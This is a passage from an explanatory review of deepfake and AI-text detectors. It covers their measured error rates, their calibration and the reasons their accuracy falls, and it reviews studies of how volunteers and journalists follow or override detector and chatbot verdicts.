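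*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, July 2026) tested 36 tools on 100 images chosen to be difficult, such as near-duplicate face swaps and real photographs edited with AI on a phone. The set had 79 fakes and 21 genuine images.

| Tool | Type | Fakes missed | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial detector | 1 of 78 (no verdict on one) | 3 of 21 |
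| Reality Defender | Commercial detector | 13 of 79 | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | Commercial detector | 51 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | Commercial detector | 55 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | Commercial detector | 59 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Gemini | Chatbot model | 38 of 79 | 1 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Chatbot model | 51 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| GPT | Chatbot model | 61 of 79 | 2 of 21 |
| GLM 5.2 | Chatbot model | 8 of 79 | 21 of 21 |

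With 21 genuine images and a single run per tool, one more false alarm raises the false-positive rate by almost five percentage points, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Some differences are still large enough to be informative. Hive missed 18.5% of the political images in 2025 and 70% in this test, so users can't rely on one accuracy figure for a tool in every setting.

Overall accuracy can also make a useless detector look good. GLM 5.2 was right on 71 of the 100 images because it called nearly all of them fake and most of them were fake. On a news desk where most pictures are genuine, it would be wrong about most of them.

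In April and May 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs of the war between the United States and Iran. The tools called the photographs AI-generated in 13% of cases, and the worst, ScamAI, flagged six of the 15. Hive and Sightengine flagged none, according to PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*. Both were also among the tools that missed most of the difficult fakes in July. A picture desk could therefore take a "fake" verdict from either of them seriously, but a "real" verdict is weak evidence that a photograph is authentic.

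### Why accuracy falls

A detector learns to separate the fakes in its training set from the genuine items by using whatever differences work, including some that have nothing to do with fakery. If the fakes in a collection were all saved at one compression level and the real pictures at another, a detector can score very well by measuring compression, but this shortcut no longer works outside the laboratory. Deshmukh and colleagues cite research that found shortcuts of this kind behind some high laboratory scores.

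Genuine clues also go out of date as new generators appear. Two of the open-source video detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested were on average 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models than on other videos. Diffusion models are the technology behind recent text-to-video generators. After the researchers trained the detectors on part of the new collection, the gap shrank to about 5%. Regular retraining helps, but somebody has to collect and label the new fakes first. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that three widely used audio test sets contain no speech from several recent generators, so a high score on them is little evidence that a detector can recognize those generators' voices.

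Retraining helped less with fakes that alter only part of a scene. Most video detectors are designed on the assumption that a fake clip is manipulated throughout and that the changes are in the face. Even after retraining, they were 17% less accurate on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, and 35% less accurate where someone had altered an object, a body or a location. Detectors can also fail when people use them on the wrong kind of fake. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a tool for detecting AI-generated images that rated a screenshot from a deepfake video of Vladimir Putin as probably real, because its developers hadn't trained it to find face swaps.

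Compression, resizing and screenshots strip information from a file as people share it. Many detectors depend on very fine detail, which is lost first. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) attributes the collapse in some audio detectors' performance to noise and compression, which wipe out the high-frequency traces the detectors seem to rely on. The human-rights organisation WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which puts fact-checkers in touch with forensic experts. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak of WITNESS, describes a video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine. Its quality was too poor for detection tools to help.

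When Lin and colleagues further compressed, blurred and rotated their political images, most detectors' AUC hardly changed, probably because the files had already lost fine detail on social media. A journalist may therefore gain much more from obtaining the original file than from finding a slightly better copy.

Short audio clips contain little speech to analyse, and some open-source detectors accept only four seconds at a time, so a pause can fill most of what they receive. Chandra and colleagues found that retrained audio detectors were 35% less accurate on silent segments and 18% less accurate when music was playing. Music mostly led them to miss fakes, which is a serious weakness because people who make fakes often add music. Overlapping voices and unusual recording conditions also make detection harder. Experts in the response force couldn't settle whether a walkie-talkie conversation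 from the war in Sudan was genuine, because radio speech covers different frequencies from the recordings in the training data.

Detectors may be less accurate, and therefore less fair, for languages and faces that are rare in their training sets. The retrained audio detectors were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with more than 100,000 recordings in six languages and regional varieties, in which the organisers simulated compression, noise and echo. It concludes that this combination of varied languages and distorted sound remains difficult. The evidence on faces is mixed. In one WITNESS case, darker skin and heavy compression together hindered analysis of a video of a Ghanaian politician. Experts who examined popular training sets found mostly white faces, and reported that content showing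 people who were not white was more likely to be labelled fake. Chandra and colleagues found no significant effect of skin colour on image detectors, but those detectors performed so badly on all faces that a difference would have been hard to see.

Some people also alter fakes to get them past detectors. A detection rate measured on fakes made without that effort is therefore too high for these, which matters most in propaganda and fraud.

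A user who knows these causes can discount a verdict on a noisy clip or a tiny screenshot. But many errors have no visible cause, and some will occur on clean, ordinary files. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, only about a third of the audio errors involved background music, and about 5% of the image errors involved text laid over the picture.

### What a score of 70% means

A score of 70% may be just a point on the detector's internal scale, rather than a 70% chance that the verdict is right. Training a detector to score fakes higher than genuine items helps it rank them usefully, but doesn't ensure that 70% of the items scored "70%" are fake. It may also be unclear what the number measures. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) gives the example of a photograph that a tool rates "70 percent human" and "30 percent artificial". A reporter can't tell from this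 result which parts were altered, or whether the alteration changed what the picture shows.

Testing whether scores match probabilities requires many items with known answers. The tester sorts them into groups by score, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compares the average score in each group with the share that is really fake. If a detector gives 200 images scores of around 70% and 140 of them are fake, the scores in that group are calibrated. If only 90 are fake, a score of 70% means a 45% chance on this material. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

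error = Σ (n_g / N) × |f_g − s_g|

Here n_g is the number of items in group g, N is the total number of items, f_g is the share of the group that is fake and s_g is its average score. An error of zero means that the average score matches the share of fakes in every group. Measuring this error reliably takes a lot of data. Dividing a test of 100 images among ten groups leaves about ten in each, too few to distinguish a 70% share of fakes from 50%.

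In a small test by Deshmukh and colleagues, Hive and TruthScan generally scored fake images higher than real ones, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.92. But the researchers counted an image as fake only if its score passed 50%, and most of the fakes scored lower. Of the 76 images that Hive scored below 50%, 55 were fake, partly because the set contained an unusually large number of fakes. Still, a user who read those scores as the probability that an image was fake would have been badly wrong.

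A lower threshold would have caught more of the fakes. Choosing one requires local examples already known to be real or fake, and Lin and colleagues point out that detector users usually lack them. Even a well-chosen threshold can go out of date as the mix of fakes changes.

### Machine-written text

The best text detectors are now better than their reputation suggests. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023, after reporting that it caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. That same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as machine-written, but almost none of the essays by American schoolchildren used for comparison. Many early detectors measured how predictable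 each word was, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words in common patterns.

The economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas obtained very different results in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), which tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older open-source detector on writing of several kinds and lengths. The commercial detectors did better than the open-source one. Pangram made almost no errors of either kind, even on passages of under 50 words and on text run through software meant to disguise it. It was the only one of the four that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy.

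At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would still flag about 50 of them. Some cases are also mixed, as when a student writes a paragraph, has a chatbot rewrite it and then edits the result. Tests on passages written wholly by a person or wholly by a model don't show how well a detector handles such text, and it is hard even to say what the right verdict would be. Schools can't safely assume that Pangram's figures apply to other detectors.

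### Claims, and chatbots as checkers

In an early evaluation of automated fact-checking cited by Warren and colleagues (2025), journalists found that a system had classified about 59% of claims correctly. The winning system in AVeriTeC, a 2024 competition that used real claims fact-checkers had already investigated, scored 63%. A verdict counted as correct in that competition only if the system had also retrieved adequate evidence. The two percentages aren't comparable because this standard is stricter, but both are too low for an editor to publish a verdict without reading it first.

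Chatbots have since become the fact-checking systems that most people use. Full Fact's 2026 trial, described earlier, recorded serious errors but no error rate. In a test described in CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by photojournalists and asked whether each was real, who took it, and where and when. The chatbots often gave wrong answers. A model can rarely identify a photograph's origin from the pixels alone. It has to find the original, and if it doesn't, it may produce a plausible answer anyway.

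Chatbots do better, though unevenly, when asked only whether a picture is AI-generated. Lin and colleagues asked several to score each political image and video from 0 to 100. GPT-5 ranked the images about as well as the best commercial detectors, but with the cut-off at 50 it missed 18% of the fake images and 37% of the fake videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 6.5% and 25%. On the harder images of July 2026, Gemini missed almost half the fakes and GPT more than three quarters. Companies have since released newer models, so these rates may already be out of date. But a newsroom can't assume the newer models do better, because companies don't train general chatbots mainly for this task.

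### The two McConnell photographs

The tools performed differently on the two McConnell pictures of July 2026 described earlier, one fake and one genuine. The Kentucky senator went into hospital on 14 June and then largely disappeared from public view. On 7 July, an account on X posted the fake picture of him on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, reports that a checking tool found a SynthID watermark pointing to OpenAI's image generator, and that the picture had visual flaws typical of AI. The fact-checking site Snopes had identified it as AI-generated by 8 July, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*.

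On 12 July the senator's office released a real photograph of him sitting with his wife and holding a newspaper. McCullough reports that neither OpenAI's nor Google's checking tool found any signal in it. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University analysed its pixels with his laboratory's own method, and Hany Farid's team examined the faces, lighting and shading. Neither found evidence of AI. News photographs are rarely, if ever, checked more thoroughly, yet these checks produced no positive proof that the photograph was real. Grok's answers to users gave the photograph's date as April 2023.

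The best evidence for the date was the newspaper in the picture, which matched the sports page of that day's Washington Post. McCullough also found no earlier copy of the picture online, though a different one from May 2023 showed McConnell in the same checked shirt, which may have encouraged the rumour. None of this proves the date. The senator's office was the picture's only source, and Stamm said there was no ironclad way to date a photograph once someone had sent it over the internet.

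The clean results from OpenAI's and Google's tools added little, because many fakes have no detectable watermark. Suppose the tools find a watermark in 40% of the AI-generated pictures a newsroom receives. The other 60% give the same clean result as a real photograph. If a picture is equally likely to be real or AI-generated before the check, a clean result lowers the probability that it is AI-generated only from 50% to 37.5%. The 40% figure is invented, and a newsroom would have trouble estimating its own because it never learns about the fakes it misses. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its stories about fake images but advises against relying on it alone (Snopes' *Fauci rumors, spotting AI images and more*).

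A low score from a classifier is somewhat better evidence, since a classifier doesn't need cooperation from the generator's maker. But the classifier covers only the kinds of fakery that its developer trained it to find. One successful test can show that a picture is fake, but to prove it genuine, an investigator would have to rule out every method of faking it, including some that nobody has studied yet. Experts in WITNESS's response force faced this problem with a video of a speech by a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana, which the candidate himself dismissed as a deepfake. They concluded that the video was authentic but had difficulty proving this to others.

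### WITNESS's criteria for the field

Laboratory accuracy is a poor guide, so users need other ways to judge a tool before they depend on it. WITNESS (2025) published six criteria with a detailed checklist. It based the criteria on cases that the response force handled between March 2023 and April 2025 and on interviews with the force's experts and the fact-checkers they helped.

- **Real-world performance.** The tool should work on compressed, noisy and partly manipulated files like those its users receive, and warn them when a file is too poor to analyse.
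- **Transparency.** Users should learn what the developer trained the tool to detect, where it is unreliable and, if possible, which part of a file led to the verdict.
- **Accessibility.** Price, language, internet connection and technical skill shouldn't shut out the intended users. One fact-checker couldn't use a voice-recognition tool because it required programming in Python.
- **Fairness.** The developer should train and test the tool on a wide range of languages, accents and skin tones.
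- **Durability.** The developer should keep the tool up to date, tell users when it last changed, and withdraw it when maintenance stops.
- **Fit with other verification.** The tool's results should help with a wider investigation instead of replacing it.

The criteria have no pass mark, and WITNESS doesn't show that tools which meet more of them make fewer errors. They can also conflict, because details about training data that help users judge a verdict may help others evade the tool. A picture desk can still put most of them to a vendor as questions before it pays for anything. If the vendor can't say when it last updated its detector, or whether it has tested it on the local language, the desk has good reason to give the verdicts less weight.

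The last criterion is hardest to meet for leaked phone calls and other private recordings. There is often no original or landmark to find, so fact-checkers may have little besides a detector to rely on. These recordings also tend to have the noise and overlapping voices that make detectors unreliable. Human analysis can catch some of the errors. A detector used by the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force gave a false positive on an audio recording of Ghana's president from before a general election. The group's experts noticed the mistake because they had also analysed the recording themselves.

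## Do people follow correct verdicts and reject wrong ones?

A detector's errors do little harm if the person using it can tell which verdicts are wrong. Researchers have tested whether people can do this mainly with lay volunteers, who judge pictures, videos or headlines shown alongside an AI's verdict. These volunteers stuck with their first answers more than people who warn of blind faith in machines would expect. They were only slightly more likely to change an answer when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

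### Good and bad corrections

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. One dataset is about deepfake videos and another about news headlines, while the rest range from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it wrongly contradicted them.

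These rates correspond to Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, relative AI reliance (0.34) and relative self-reliance (0.80). They add up to 1.14, slightly more than the 1 that random switching would give, so people could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Their main mistake was relying on the AI too little. Because the AI was usually right, they lost about five times as many correct answers by rejecting its good advice as by accepting its bad advice.

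*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies with 15,016 participants. In one of them, volunteers watched a video and used a slider to show how certain they were that it was genuine or a deepfake. They then saw a leading detection model's estimate of the probability that it was a deepfake and could revise their answer. The model was right on 78% of the 54 videos. Participants who saw its predictions were more accurate overall than either people or the model alone, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate. The videos came from a competition held before today's video generators existed, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

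Wrong verdicts also did damage in an experiment on headlines. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to a representative sample of 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw only the headlines, and others also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5. The chatbot called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and expressed uncertainty about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, calling three true and four false and expressing uncertainty about the other 13.

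When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline false, the share of people who believed it fell by almost 13 percentage points. When its verdict on a false headline was "unsure", belief rose by nine points, perhaps because readers took this to mean the story might be true. Its correct "false" verdicts had no significant effect on belief. Overall, participants who saw the AI fact-checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than those who saw none.

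Fact-checks by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in the true ones. DeVerna and colleagues told the participants in this group only that they would see fact-checking information, so the result doesn't show that readers prefer human fact-checkers. ChatGPT failed to confirm most true headlines, which may explain much of the difference between its effect and that of the human fact-checks. A current chatbot that can search the web would probably leave fewer true headlines unresolved.

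A third group could choose whether to open each AI fact-check. For false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false, belief was 29 points higher among people who opened the fact-check than among those who didn't. Reading a correct debunk seems unlikely to have caused this. People may have opened the checks on stories they already found plausible, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations because participants chose for themselves. The same problem affects any comparison between professionals who consult a detector and those who don't.

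People don't always under-rely on AI, and they may rely on it more when they have little idea of the answer themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions that an AI model answered with low confidence. Seeing the model's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17 points on the 46 questions it got right. On the 76 it got wrong, people adopted its answer more than half the time. Their accuracy on those questions didn't fall, so presumably many would have answered wrongly anyway.

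### Two imaginary detectors

Zhou and colleagues studied what people do when they are told a detector's false-positive rate. They recruited 400 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and obtained 390 valid responses. Each participant judged 32 pictures of faces with one detector and 32 with another. Half the faces were synthetic. The researchers described one detector as having a false-positive rate of 3% and the other as having a rate of 30%.

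The researchers made up both detectors and wrote their verdicts so that each detector was wrong on half the real faces and half the synthetic ones. A "fake" verdict was therefore as likely for a real face as for a synthetic one, so it was no evidence that the face was synthetic. Before they began, half the participants had read about harms from deepfakes, such as faked kidnappings. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the detector.

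| Participants | Stated false-positive rate | "Fake" verdicts followed | "Real" verdicts followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not read about harms | 3% | 59% | 67% |
| Had not read about harms | 30% | 53% | 74% |
| Had read about harms | 3% | 57% | 70% |
| Had read about harms | 30% | 63% | 72% |

These rates combine correct and incorrect verdicts, so they measure how much people followed the verdicts but not whether they followed the right ones. It is also unclear whether participants relied on the detectors too much or too little. Given how the researchers had produced the verdicts, any reliance on them was too much, but participants couldn't know that. The instructions illustrated the 3% rate by saying that 3 of every 100 photos identified as fake would actually be real. That is the share of "fake" verdicts that are wrong, not a false-positive rate, and it implies that a "fake" verdict is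 right 97% of the time. Someone who believed this and followed fewer than 60% of those verdicts was relying on the detector far too little.

Participants followed "real" verdicts more than "fake" ones in every row. They may have been reluctant to accept an accusation from software they distrusted, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, or they may have thought that most of the faces looked real. In the first row, participants called 67% of the faces real after a "real" verdict and 41% after a "fake" one. If they would have called 54% real without the detector, each verdict shifted that share by 13 percentage points. No group judged the faces without a detector, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

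Among people who hadn't read about harms, a higher stated false-positive rate made "fake" verdicts less persuasive and "real" verdicts more persuasive. The first effect is sensible, and the second may be too if participants reasoned that a detector that flags too many faces is unlikely to miss a fake. That is often true when a developer has set a low threshold for flagging. But the instructions contained no information about false negatives, so participants had to guess, as customers do when a vendor publishes only one of the two error rates.

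Telling people about the error rates barely changed their trust. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.75 for the detector with the 3% rate and 3.62 for the one with the 30% rate. The same people rated their trust in other humans at 5.34. Trust in a detector didn't significantly predict whether someone followed its "fake" verdicts, and it had almost no relation to following its "real" ones. Average trust in both detectors was below the midpoint of the scale, so the result may not hold for people who trust their detector.

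The claims about risk are weaker. People who had read about harms followed the "fake" verdicts of the supposedly worse detector more often than those of the supposedly better one, while the other group did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who feel at risk would rather have false alarms than missed fakes. However, at the end of the experiment, the group that had read about harms rated the risk of deepfakes at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the other group. The effect of the reading may have worn off by then, or the reading may have changed behaviour for some other reason, so the experiment doesn't show that a greater sense of risk was responsible.

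### When no warning appears

People can also draw conclusions from the absence of a verdict, and Harris fears that this "implied truth effect" will make them trust unflagged videos. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) explains the effect with a model in which even a perfectly rational reader becomes more confident in a headline because it has no warning.

Suppose a reader expects half of 100 headlines to be true. She thinks fact-checkers have examined half of the headlines, never make mistakes, and put a warning on every false one they find. She therefore expects warnings on 25 of the 50 false headlines. Of the 75 headlines without a warning, 50 are true, so the chance that any one of these is true rises from 50% to 67%. If she thinks the fact-checkers have examined only one headline in 20, the chance rises to just 51%. Readers who overestimate how much has been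 checked will therefore trust headlines without warnings too much.

Pennycook and colleagues asked 5,271 American volunteers to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines. Some volunteers saw a warning on half of the false headlines that fact-checkers disputed the story. Compared with people who saw no warnings, they rated the marked headlines as somewhat less accurate and the unmarked ones as somewhat more accurate. In a second study, with 1,568 people, warnings changed willingness to share headlines in the same way. The effect on unmarked headlines disappeared when the researchers also labelled some true headlines "TRUE", since it was then clear that nobody had checked the unlabelled ones.

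Labels on AI-generated pictures have a small effect on what people believe. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users a dozen posts, six of which contained AI-generated or altered images. In two of the three groups, three of those six had a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels reduced people's belief that the events shown had really happened by about 0.27 standard deviations. For posts without a label, belief rose by about a fifth as much.

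The implied truth effect depends on some items having no verdict, so it applies better to software that only raises alarms than to detectors that label every item. One example is a monitoring system that highlights suspicious posts for a health agency. Staff who see no alert may assume that the software checked a post and found it harmless, when it may never have collected the post. Some researchers, including Zhou and colleagues, have linked the effect to people's readiness to accept a detector's "real" verdicts, but every face in their experiment had a verdict.

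### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

People may also judge a verdict by who or what gave it, particularly when they don't know how accurate the source has been. Fu and Hanaki (2026), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students at Osaka University to estimate what percentage of a Japanese news article a person had written. Of the 30 articles, ten were written by people, ten were generated by GPT-2, an early language model, and ten began with human writing and ended with GPT-2's. After giving an estimate, each student saw one from either ChatGPT or another student, and could then revise their own.

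Fu and Hanaki measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student who first answers 40, sees advice of 80 and then answers 60 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. In the main experiment, with 87 students, the average weight was 0.59 for ChatGPT's advice and 0.33 for other students' advice. But the two sources were almost equally accurate, at 72.1% for ChatGPT and 71.9% for other students, where accuracy is 100% minus the average error in percentage points. Answering 50 every time would have scored 60.3%.

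The students' main error may have been relying too little on each other, rather than too much on ChatGPT. When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging them is usually best, which means giving each a weight of 0.5. By that standard, the students gave ChatGPT slightly too much weight and each other much too little. Consistent with this, students who saw ChatGPT's estimates improved from 70.3% to 73.4%, while those who saw other students' estimates improved from 71.3% to 72.7%.

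In 2025 Fu and Hanaki ran the experiment with another 133 students and added advice from linguists. The students gave the linguists' estimates a weight of 0.55, ChatGPT's 0.51 and those of earlier students 0.32. The linguists were less accurate than ChatGPT, averaging 69.2%, though they had less reason to try hard because they weren't paid for accuracy. The students didn't know this and apparently relied on the word "expert".

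*Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025) reports stronger evidence of misplaced faith in AI from a related experiment. Participants could pay for help from a detector based on ChatGPT or from another participant. They offered more for the detector, although it didn't help them more. Human help was better on articles written by GPT-4o, a much newer model than GPT-2. Participants became more likely to raise their offers for the detector even after receiving feedback on performance.

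### Against the better of the two

An organisation needs to know whether staff and a detector together make more accurate decisions than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

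The rates from Berger and colleagues show how both can be true. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person was initially wrong. In about 13, the person was right and the AI was wrong. The person's accuracy changes by the share of cases in which they accept a good correction, minus the share in which they accept a bad one:

21 × 0.34 − 13 × 0.20 ≈ +4.5 percentage points

Compared with the AI alone, the pair gains the cases in which the person overrules a wrong answer and loses those in which the person overrules a right one:

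13 × 0.80 − 21 × 0.66 ≈ −3.5 percentage points

These figures are rough because they combine averages from very different tasks. They suggest that people would match the AI if they accepted about half of the good corrections, instead of a third, and still rejected 80% of the bad ones.

The result depends heavily on whether people or the AI do better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one research team that used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Perhaps people who are good at a task can also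 tell when the AI is wrong.

A person and an AI together can also be more accurate than either alone when neither is much better than the other, provided they make different mistakes. This was true of the deepfake videos that Groh and colleagues used. The Osaka students who saw ChatGPT's estimates were also slightly more accurate than ChatGPT, probably because averaging two estimates cancels some of the errors.

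If a text detector is much better than people at recognising machine-written prose, a reader who overrules it after only rereading the text will usually replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. A teacher who has seen the student's drafts may be better able to catch the detector's mistakes, because she has evidence that it lacks.

Berger and colleagues simulated another way to combine people and AI, using answers that people in the ten datasets had given without help. A person and an AI each decide independently, and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks any tie. In every dataset, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 points overall. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time, twice as often as people who were shown its correct advice accepted it. But when the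 AI was wrong, the second person disagreed with it only 47% of the time, while people who saw its advice rejected it 80% of the time.

At those rates, the tiebreaker is worth having only if the AI is right in at least about half of the disagreements. Some of the video detectors described earlier might not be right that often on difficult material. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

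The experiments may also underestimate how well people could do, because most gave participants no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those conditions, though the evidence is tentative and no experiment had compared feedback with no feedback. But professionals who use detectors often don't find out the right answers either, so the experiments without feedback may be more realistic in this respect.

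### From volunteers to professionals

Some of these findings probably apply to professionals. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. Berger and colleagues, whose data included dermatologists and experienced colonoscopists, could compare people by skill in five datasets. The more skilled people were more accurate overall but not consistently better at telling good advice from bad. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that moderators find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, to about the same degree as other people do.

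None of this evidence comes from journalists, teachers or public-health workers using a detector in their jobs. The percentages are also poor predictions of how these groups would behave, partly because half of the items were fake in most of the experiments on faked media and false headlines. If only one item in 20 is fake, most "fake" verdicts may be wrong, and habitually rejecting them would do less harm than it did in the laboratory.

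The volunteers had almost no other evidence. Zhou and colleagues showed them faces without even jewellery, and the Osaka students had no internet access or phones. A picture editor can look for an earlier copy or ring the photographer, and she is much more likely to catch a wrong verdict if she does. These experiments can't show how often she would check, or whether a confident verdict would stop her from checking.

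She may also have only a few minutes, whereas the Osaka students could take as long as they liked over their estimates. Berger and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people are more likely to default to an AI's answer under time pressure, especially if they know that it usually outperforms them. The students' stubbornness may therefore be a poor guide to how journalists behave on deadline.

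Most of the volunteers worked alone, but professionals can ask a colleague. Lee and Zhu (2026), in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, found that groups identified machine-written paragraphs more accurately than individuals did. Colleagues can also pass on a detector's mistake, however. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) points out that when people can see one another's judgements, one user's reliance on an AI can influence later users.

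Participants in these experiments also had little to lose from a mistake. Zhou's participants earned a flat hourly rate, and the Osaka students could lose at most 2,300 yen (roughly $15) on one randomly chosen answer. In professional settings, a wrongly accused student can lose a degree, and a journalist who publishes a fake can lose a job. These higher stakes might make professionals check more carefully, but they might also make them follow the detector so that they can use its verdict to defend a decision that turns out to be wrong.

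## When do journalists trust detectors too much or too little?

Journalists tend to use a detector as a fallback. When researchers observed journalists working on simulated breaking news, the journalists contacted sources first and turned to the detector when they ran into obstacles. A few then gave its result too much weight. In interviews about their real work, fact-checkers more often say they have tried detectors and decided not to depend on them. Neither the simulations nor the interviews show how often journalists in newsrooms trust detectors too much or too little.

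### A role-playing game about breaking news

The most direct evidence comes from *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which used role-playing exercises based on the game Dungeons & Dragons. In these exercises, 24 American journalists handled breaking-news stories involving videos that were hard to authenticate. They decided how to investigate, dealt with characters in the story, and chose what to publish and when. They could also use DeFake, a detector the researchers had developed for journalists.

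The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* reports that journalists in the study relied first on established methods, such as contacting known sources, and that some turned to the detector when they faced an obstacle such as a lack of time. The journalists verified a video more thoroughly if it could have a large social or political impact. A few relied on the detector too much, especially when its result matched their first impression. CJR reports that this also happened when other attempts to verify a video had been inconclusive.

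While the tool was still in development, journalists told the same team that they did not intend to leave final decisions entirely to software, according to the South Carolina broadcaster SCETV. A journalist can sincerely hold that principle and still stop checking too early, because the decision feels like her own when the detector only confirms what she already thought.

Journalists can sometimes reasonably accept a detector's confirmation. Suppose a journalist is 70% sure that a video is fake (odds of 7 to 3). The example detector used earlier has a likelihood ratio of nine, so a "fake" verdict from it would raise her odds to 63 to 3, or about 95%. The best open-source video detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, so the same verdict from it would leave her 79% sure. If 95% is enough for her to stop checking but 79% isn't, stopping after the second detector's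 verdict would mean relying on it too much.

Detector results that contradicted a participant's other checks often made the participant less certain, and made some suspicious of other characters in the story, according to passages CJR quotes from the study. Becoming less certain is a sensible response to conflicting evidence. Suspecting the characters is riskier because it can lead a journalist to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a witness vouches for a video and the detector then flags it. If the journalist concludes that the witness is lying, and later treats the lie as a further reason to think the video is fake, both of her reasons come from the same detector result.

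Sohrawardi also ran the game with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, time pressure, the impact of the story and explicit suspicions about a video all affected how participants used the detector. The exercises revealed both automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. When a detector contradicts a journalist, automation bias would lead her to adopt its answer, but confirmation bias would lead her to explain it away. When the detector confirms her suspicion, both biases would lead her to accept the result, which may be why the American participants over-relied on the detector mainly in that situation.

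A sample of 24 people can reveal a habit but is too small to show how common it is. If one journalist in ten over-relies on detectors, a random sample of 24 has a 92% chance of including at least one who does. But if four of the 24 over-rely on them, the true share among journalists could plausibly be from about 5% to 37%.

Because the stories were invented, the researchers knew whether each video was fake and could tell when someone had followed a wrong result, which a newsroom may never discover. But the exercise also supplied a detector and deliberately difficult videos, so participants may have used the tool more than they would at work. Their mistakes also couldn't damage their careers. The findings are therefore better evidence of how over-reliance can happen than of how often it does.

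### Why fact-checkers hold back

Veronika Solopova interviewed fact-checkers, AI developers and officials in Germany and Ukraine for *From Trust to Truth* (2025). The German newsrooms included the broadcasters DW and RBB and the investigative outlet CORRECTIV. The Ukrainian organisations included VoxUkraine and Detector Media, which both do fact-checking.

These fact-checkers used some AI tools but were much warier of those that return a verdict. Many used reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture, and teams in both countries used InVID, a browser extension for examining images and videos. Solopova asked respondents to rate 16 uses of AI on the risk scale in the EU's AI Act, from 1 for unacceptable risk to 4 for minimal risk. Reverse image search averaged 3.5, while German fact-checkers gave an average of about 1.7 to software that classifies text, images, video or audio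 as factual or not. Only 11 people completed the ratings, but the preference makes sense, because an earlier copy of a picture is evidence that a fact-checker can examine and show to readers.

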